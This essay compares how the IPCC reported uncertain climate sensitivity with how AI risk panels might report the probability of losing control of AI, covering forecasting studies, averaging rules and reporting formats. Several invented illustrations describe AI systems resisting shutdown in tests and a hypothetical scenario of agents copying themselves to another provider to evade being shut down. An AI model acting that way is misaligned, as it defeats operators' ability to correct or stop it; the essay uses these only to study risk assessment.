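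The gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's study is much harder to attribute to wording, since both groups answered the same question. The concerned participants' median was about 170 times the sceptics', whereas the highest recent central value for ECS, 4.8°C, is 2.2 times the lowest. But the institute deliberately chose people from opposite sides, so the two medians show how far apart the camps are, not how many experts belong to each.

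On the IPCC's scale, both groups would call the catastrophe "unlikely" (at most 33%), and the sceptics could also call it "extremely unlikely" (at most 5%). If a panel reported only "unlikely", both groups would accept that as true, but it would hide almost all of their disagreement.

None of these figures can replace the probability that the panels leave out. An existential catastrophe from AI could happen without a loss of control, for example if someone used AI to design a pandemic virus. A loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it could also fall far short of extinction. The time periods differ too. If a 20% risk between 2024 and 2100 were spread evenly, the chance in any five years would be about 1.5%. Someone who expects the danger from the next few generations of AI systems would put much more of the 20% into the next decade, and a figure for 2100 does not show how the respondents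 spread the risk over time.

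## Which lessons carry over to AI risk, and which do not

A panel with two conflicting estimates can always average them. In 2013 this would have worked well enough for climate sensitivity. Otto and colleagues estimated an ECS of 2.0°C from observed warming, and the climate models averaged 3.2°C. The arithmetic mean of the two is 2.6°C and the geometric mean is 2.5°C, so it hardly matters which mean the panel uses.

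For AI, the combined estimate depends largely on the rule used to combine forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

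Who sits on the panel matters even more. Suppose a panel has 40 members, like the UN's, and each member holds one of the two values.

| Members holding the lower and higher value | ECS, arithmetic mean | ECS, geometric mean | AI catastrophe, arithmetic mean | AI catastrophe, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lower, 10 higher | 2.3°C | 2.2°C | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 20 lower, 20 higher | 2.6°C | 2.5°C | 10.1% | 1.5% |
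| 10 lower, 30 higher | 2.9°C | 2.8°C | 15.0% | 5.6% |

The highest result for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is 1.3 times the lowest, while the highest result for AI risk is 35 times the lowest, so whoever appointed the members of an AI risk panel would influence its published figure more than any evidence the members read.

The arithmetic mean of the two groups' estimates suits someone who thinks there is an even chance that either group is right, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks both are estimating the same thing and are each wrong by some multiple. The evidence on AI does not settle which description is better.

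The institute had chosen people from opposite sides, and other groups disagree less. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that in an earlier tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 1.7% and the geometric mean is 1.1%. A panel with that amount of disagreement could defend publishing an average much more easily, but it would first have to find out how far apart its members are.

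### Testing the comparison

The IPCC could give a range for ECS without a best estimate because ECS is a temperature, and the range came with a probability of containing its true value. A loss of control over AI is an event that will either happen or not, so its probability is the whole estimate. The closest climate equivalent of that probability is the chance that ECS exceeds some dangerous value, such as 4.5°C.

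AI panels also need to define the event they are forecasting, and their current definitions differ or are missing. The Forecasting Research Institute's results show how much this can matter. When it asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups disagreed far more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Agreement about the next thousand years is of little use to a government planning for the next ten, but a panel that fixed the event and the period would at least learn how much disagreement remained.

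Climate scientists had several ways to estimate ECS, and each produced a temperature. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists the equivalent data for AI as experiments and benchmarks, records of past incidents, and expert judgement. Benchmarks help show whether a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to how often someone will use it or how much harm will follow. Loss of control has no historical analogues. Only expert judgement yields a probability directly, and experts need the other two kinds of data to form a judgement.

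In 2013 the IPCC declined to count expert elicitations as evidence because the experts had relied on the same studies as its own authors. An AI panel that followed this rule would have almost no evidence left to combine. It would therefore have no ready equivalent of the method that narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, which multiplied the likelihoods from independent lines of evidence.

Climate scientists could also find out why their estimates disagreed. Accounting for the pattern effect alone raised the estimate of Otto and colleagues from 2.0 to 2.8°C, which closed two thirds of the gap with the models. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar explanation in people's reasoning about AI risk. In 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10 to 0.12%, and the concerned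 group's from 25 to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The institute estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

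No measurement can directly correct an assumption of that kind. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, such as AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their views. The forecasts are more than three years old, and much of the laboratory evidence the panels cite is newer. A panel could ask the same questions again to see whether the gap has changed.

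The risk from AI, unlike ECS, depends on what people do after reading the assessment. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of losing control is 20% without new safeguards and 2% with them, and that there is a 50% chance that governments require them. The overall chance of losing control is then 11%. If a panel publishes that figure and the alarm raises the chance that governments act to 90%, the overall chance of losing control falls to 3.8% and the published figure is wrong. The two conditional figures, 20% and 2%, remain correct. The IPCC handles emissions this way, projecting the warming for each scenario and leaving the choice of scenario to governments. AI panels can copy this practice directly.

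The evidence on AI also changes faster than the evidence on climate sensitivity. The IPCC took eight years to restore its best estimate, which was still useful because the planet's sensitivity had not changed. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double almost 14 times in eight years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence wrote that in its field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), a United Nations University policy brief, describes the panel's task as producing an annual report. Annual reports are much more frequent than the IPCC's, but a finding about current systems can still go out of date within a year.

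### The missing 17%

In AR4, the IPCC had to describe the chance of a dangerous outcome. Robert Socolow, a Princeton engineer who advises policymakers, recounts in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements* (2011) how he wanted to explain to a general audience how likely an ECS above 4.5°C was. AR4 had called the range from 2 to 4.5°C likely. Socolow took this to mean a 66% chance and split the remaining 34% evenly between values below and above the range, which left a 17% chance, or about one in six, of an ECS above 4.5°C.

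AR4 does not give the 17% figure for climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. It says that higher values "cannot be excluded", a phrase Socolow compared to the language of a stock prospectus. A 17% chance is easier to grasp, since it is about the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Socolow obtained an unpublished chart that Martin Manning, one of the leaders of the physical-science group, had drawn to help the authors deliberate. The chart labelled the region above 4.5°C both "17%" and "cannot be excluded". Manning explained that some authors had thought such values very unlikely and others had thought the upper end too hard to pin down, and the published phrase was acceptable to both groups.

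Socolow's 17% assumes that "likely" means exactly 66% and that the tails are equal, and the IPCC's definition requires neither. But the eleven published probability distributions for ECS that Socolow examined did disagree. Four put the chance of a value above 4.5°C between 22 and 28%, five put it between 3 and 9%, and the other two put it at 14 and 48%. Socolow thought that if the split persisted in the literature, the IPCC should report that there were two camps and explain why.

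Socolow proposed a model sentence for AR5, in which some authors would put the chance at 17% and others at 5%, "and, in some detail, here's why". The IPCC's 2013 summary box on sensitivity described no such split. The proposal is more useful for AI than it was for climate, because IPCC authors could have reported an average instead without much harm. The average of 17% and 5% is 11% by one rule and 9% by the other.

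AI panels now use wording much like "cannot be excluded". *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports the UN panel's conclusion that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. People who put the chance of such harm at 0.12% and people who put it at 20% can both accept that conclusion.

Socolow also wanted the IPCC to use the most restrictive word that applies. If one doctor thinks a girl has a 93% chance of growing above a certain height and another thinks 81%, both could call it "likely". Socolow would have the report call the first estimate "very likely" and the second "likely", because using "likely" for both would make the doctors appear to agree. By that rule, the sceptics in the AI study considered a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) and the concerned group considered it "unlikely". A panel could publish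 both words with the reasons behind each.

### How the search for agreement can lower an estimate

Socolow thought that groups of experts tend to stay silent about improbable, poorly understood outcomes. *Discerning Experts*, a 2019 book by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and five colleagues, investigates how this happens in assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It draws on archives and 47 interviews with 42 scientists (Stewart 2021).

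*Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, in Scientific American, gives a hypothetical example in which most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts 1 to 10 as possible, so the group reports that range and drops the 100. The article also gives a real case from AR4. Some experts feared the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up fairly soon, some expected this only in the distant future, and some thought the data too poor for any estimate. All agreed that it would probably break up in the long run if it did not do so soon, and the IPCC reported the distant risk.

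Concerns about reputation had the same effect. Many scientists worried that overestimating a threat would damage their credibility, and thought that underestimating it would do them little harm. The team recommended that assessors stop treating consensus as a goal, and that they acknowledge and explain substantive disagreements.

Stewart found the book's generalisations sweeping for a study of three cases. Amber Kerr, a researcher quoted in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, answered the broader claim by writing that predictions of the pace of warming had been consistent and broadly accurate since at least 1990. The history of ECS supports Kerr more than the book, since the Charney panel's value of about 3°C has survived. The book's argument is stronger for ice sheets, whose processes scientists understood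 less well.

The two groups in the AI study gave median probabilities of 90% and 88% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 170. A panel that published only what everyone accepts would include the forecast about AI's abilities and leave out the disagreement about the danger.

The direction of any bias is harder to guess than it was for climate, where scientists feared looking alarmist. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, among prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Critics could attribute a high official figure to the chair's views, and a low one to pressure from companies or governments. Recording each member's own estimate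 before the group discussion would help answer both charges.

### Deciding with more than one confidence level

Even with such a record, officials have to make decisions. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, asked how a government could use the IPCC's findings, which combine a probability range with a confidence rating. Standard decision theory requires one exact probability for each outcome and does not use confidence ratings.

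In Brian Hill's model, experts sort the possible probabilities into nested sets. The smallest set contains the probabilities that fit the evidence best, but the experts are least confident that it contains the true one. Each larger set adds less plausible probabilities, and the experts are more confident in it. The decision-maker then chooses which set to use, and needs a wider one for a major decision than for a minor one.

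AR5 reported with medium confidence that the chance of an ECS above 6°C is less than 10%. In their illustration, the IPCC could also say with high confidence that the chance is less than 20%. They found no case where the IPCC had answered the same question at two confidence levels, and recommended that it do so where the evidence allows.

In an invented example, a panel on AI risk puts the chance of a serious loss of control in the next decade at 1 to 4% with medium confidence, and at 0.1 to 20% with high confidence. A hospital can spend 5 million on backup systems that would save it 100 million if the event occurred. A government can spend 5 billion on safeguards that would save 100 billion. Both decide cautiously, by comparing the cost with the expected loss at the top of the range.

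| | Range used | Highest expected loss | Cost of protection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 to 4% (medium confidence) | 4 million | 5 million | does not buy |
| Government | 0.1 to 20% (high confidence) | 20 billion | 5 billion | buys |

The ratio of cost to benefit is the same in both cases, so comparing expected sums of money using a single probability would lead to the same advice in each. Bradley and colleagues think it is reasonable to be more cautious when more is at stake. Their approach also divides the work sensibly, with scientists saying how confident they are in each range and elected officials deciding how cautious to be.

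The rule has a serious weakness for AI. The stakes are nearly always high, so governments would nearly always use the widest range and act on its top end, in effect letting the most worried credible experts set policy. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the worst case is arguably too cautious, and mention alternatives that also give weight to the best case. In the example above, weighting the two ends equally gives an expected loss of about 10 billion, and the government would still buy.

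Nobody has calibrated confidence ratings the way the IPCC has calibrated "likely", so one team's "high confidence" may be another's "medium". AI panels would have the same problem if they rated their confidence, which they rarely do.

### Five ways to report a loss of control

The IPCC has reported uncertain quantities in at least five ways. The sample findings below apply each of them to AI, using invented numbers. In these findings, "the event" means that an AI system operates against its operators' wishes for 30 days, despite their efforts to stop it, at some time before 2036.

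To give a central value with a range, as the IPCC did in AR4 and AR6, a panel needs an agreed definition and estimates that either lie close together or differ for reasons scientists can correct. Loss of control of AI does not meet these conditions, but some factors that contribute to it do, because researchers can measure them repeatedly.

An AI risk panel could report, for example, that in tests with a simulated off switch, leading models tried to prevent a shutdown in an estimated 3% of runs, with a likely range of 1 to 7% (medium confidence).

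This says nothing about how often models would resist outside the laboratory, and a panel would have to state that next to the number.

In AR5, the IPCC gave a range for climate sensitivity but no best estimate. This format makes sense if the estimates support the same outer limits and disagree only about the middle. It also needs a stated reason for omitting the best estimate.

In a hypothetical example, four risk models put the chance of the event between 0.5% and 8%. The panel gives no central value because the result depends mainly on how quickly operators detect an escape, and the evidence on detection is poor.

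The top of such a range may be too low. Jackson and colleagues warned that modellers can cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so the modelled risk may be a lower bound on the total risk.

That warning suggests a third format, the one-sided limit, which the IPCC used in AR6 for the evidence from observed warming.

> Illustration: The chance of the event is at least 0.5% (medium confidence). The panel cannot give an upper limit.

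Giving only a lower bound like this is honest if the evidence constrains only one side. But officials may read 0.5% as the estimate, repeating the error that *Discerning Experts* found in reports on the ice sheet.

Lewis and Crok asked the IPCC in 2014 to report results separately for each kind of evidence, and Socolow had earlier asked for something similar for each camp of experts. Separate reporting is justified when each side has a coherent case and a single figure would require choosing between them. It suits current opinion on AI better than the other formats do.

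A panel could report, for example, that 21 of its 40 members put the chance of the event below 1%, 6 put it between 1 and 10%, and 13 put it above 10%. It could add that most of the lowest group expect monitoring to catch an escaping system early, and that most of the highest group expect AI systems to become better at hiding than people are at monitoring.

The counts describe 40 selected people, and a different selection would give different counts. Readers can still learn what the two sides dispute, and researchers can see that studies of monitoring would be the most informative.

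A storyline, like those the IPCC wrote for warming above its assessed range, gives no probability.

> In this hypothetical scenario, a company lets AI agents rent servers and repair their own software. After a faulty update, the agents copy themselves to a second provider to avoid an interruption. Staff shut down the first site, but the copies restore it. The panel offers this scenario for testing emergency plans and does not estimate its probability.

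A storyline is justified if each step is plausible and someone has a plan that can be tested against it. But a storyline also makes the outcome vivid, which can raise people's estimates of how likely that outcome is without any new evidence, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggested. A panel could limit this effect by rating its confidence in each step.

### Whether to publish a number anyway

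The strongest argument for giving a best estimate is that people will use one whatever the panel does. After the IPCC withheld its best estimate in 2013, carbon budgets and the US social cost of carbon still used central values for the climate's response to carbon dioxide. Published estimates of existential risk from AI run from the sceptics' 0.12% to the 99% that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If a panel gives no figure, officials can pick whichever one suits them.

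Withholding an estimate can also have the same effect as estimating zero harm. If an agency weighing the costs and benefits of a rule has no figure for the expected harm, its analysis shows only the rule's costs. Describing the risk in words only partly fills the gap. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research showing that people find verbal descriptions of risk easier to grasp but interpret the same words in widely different ways. Experts can also learn from numerical forecasts by checking whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, whereas no outcome can show that "cannot be excluded" was wrong.

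The first argument against giving a number is that it can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Risk modellers usually break a disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities. If three steps are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%, but if one cause, such as a jump in capabilities, produces all three together, the chance is 10%. Jackson and colleagues reported that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate those relationships. Jackson and colleagues warned that more detail in such models can create "a false sense of accuracy".

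The second objection is that an official estimate would come under pressure from companies and governments. Some researchers, including Jackson, have proposed probability thresholds that would trigger government action, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. If the threshold were 5%, companies and governments would have strong reasons to argue over whether the official figure should be 4% or 6%. The UN panel may not be ready for that pressure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

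False precision and lobbying are strong objections to a single official probability of losing control of AI, but weaker objections to several estimates, each with its assumptions and the number of experts who support it. A spread from below 1% to above 10% does not suggest false precision, and lobbying one panel member changes it very little. A spread is also harder to use than a single figure. If an agency has a threshold of 5% and a third of the panel is above it, the agency, not the panel, still has to decide what to do.

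Panels can sometimes help without settling the probability. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that risk models can disagree widely about expected damage but still rank the same measures in the same order. If one safeguard halves the risk and another cuts it by a tenth, the sceptic and the concerned expert will both prefer the first. But they will disagree about how much to spend on it, because halving the risk removes 0.06 percentage points by the sceptic's estimate and 10 by the concerned expert's.

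### The IPCC as a model for AI panels

Most proposals for AI panels borrow something from the IPCC. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani argued that the largest AI research conference should build consensus for policymakers. He praised the IPCC for reasoning towards agreement instead of voting, and for using standard terms for likelihood when agreement fails. The phrase "cannot be excluded" is a counterexample, since IPCC authors used this vague wording when they disagreed about a probability.

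Bommasani conceded that a focus on consensus may lead assessors to play down extreme outcomes, which AI experts disagree about most. To the objection that AI researchers are too divided, he answered that climate scientists had also disagreed vehemently. They had, but their estimates of ECS in 2013 differed by a factor of 1.6, and they had physical measurements to argue about. His better answer was that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on what to measure and on procedures for reducing the uncertainty. He also suggested surveying researchers before and after the conference, with a debate in between, to see whether discussion changes minds.

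Other writers doubt that the IPCC's procedures suit AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that no single body can be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once. A body that relies on peer-reviewed research, for example, cannot use the newest information, which AI companies hold privately. Carnegie recommended several complementary efforts, including periodic UN reports in which governments take part, as they do in the IPCC. The Next Web asked in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* whether a deliberate intergovernmental process can keep pace with AI, and added that decades of climate assessments had not guaranteed decisive action.

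Government involvement is the hardest feature of the IPCC to copy. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026) describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments attuned to political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. The IPCC gives governments a stake in its summary by having them approve it line by line. That would be a poor way to settle on a probability of losing control of AI, because the countries with the largest AI companies would be bargaining over a figure that could be used to restrict them.

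Of the IPCC's practices, the smaller tools are the ones useful for AI. A panel could define one event and one time period, and state which safeguards it assumes. It could ask each member privately for a probability before drafting begins, then publish the answers in bands, with the reasons they differ. It could attach a confidence rating, use the most restrictive likelihood term that fits each group, and repeat the question every year. The answers would still count as opinion, so the IPCC's objection to using elicitations as independent evidence would not apply.

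Under this method, members might refuse to give a number, or give one they think will influence policy. A panel of 40 is also too small to represent the field, so it would need a larger survey alongside its own answers. But after two or three rounds, readers could see whether the camps were moving closer together and whether new evidence had changed their views. Readers can't learn either from the AI Safety Report's statement that opinion "varies greatly".
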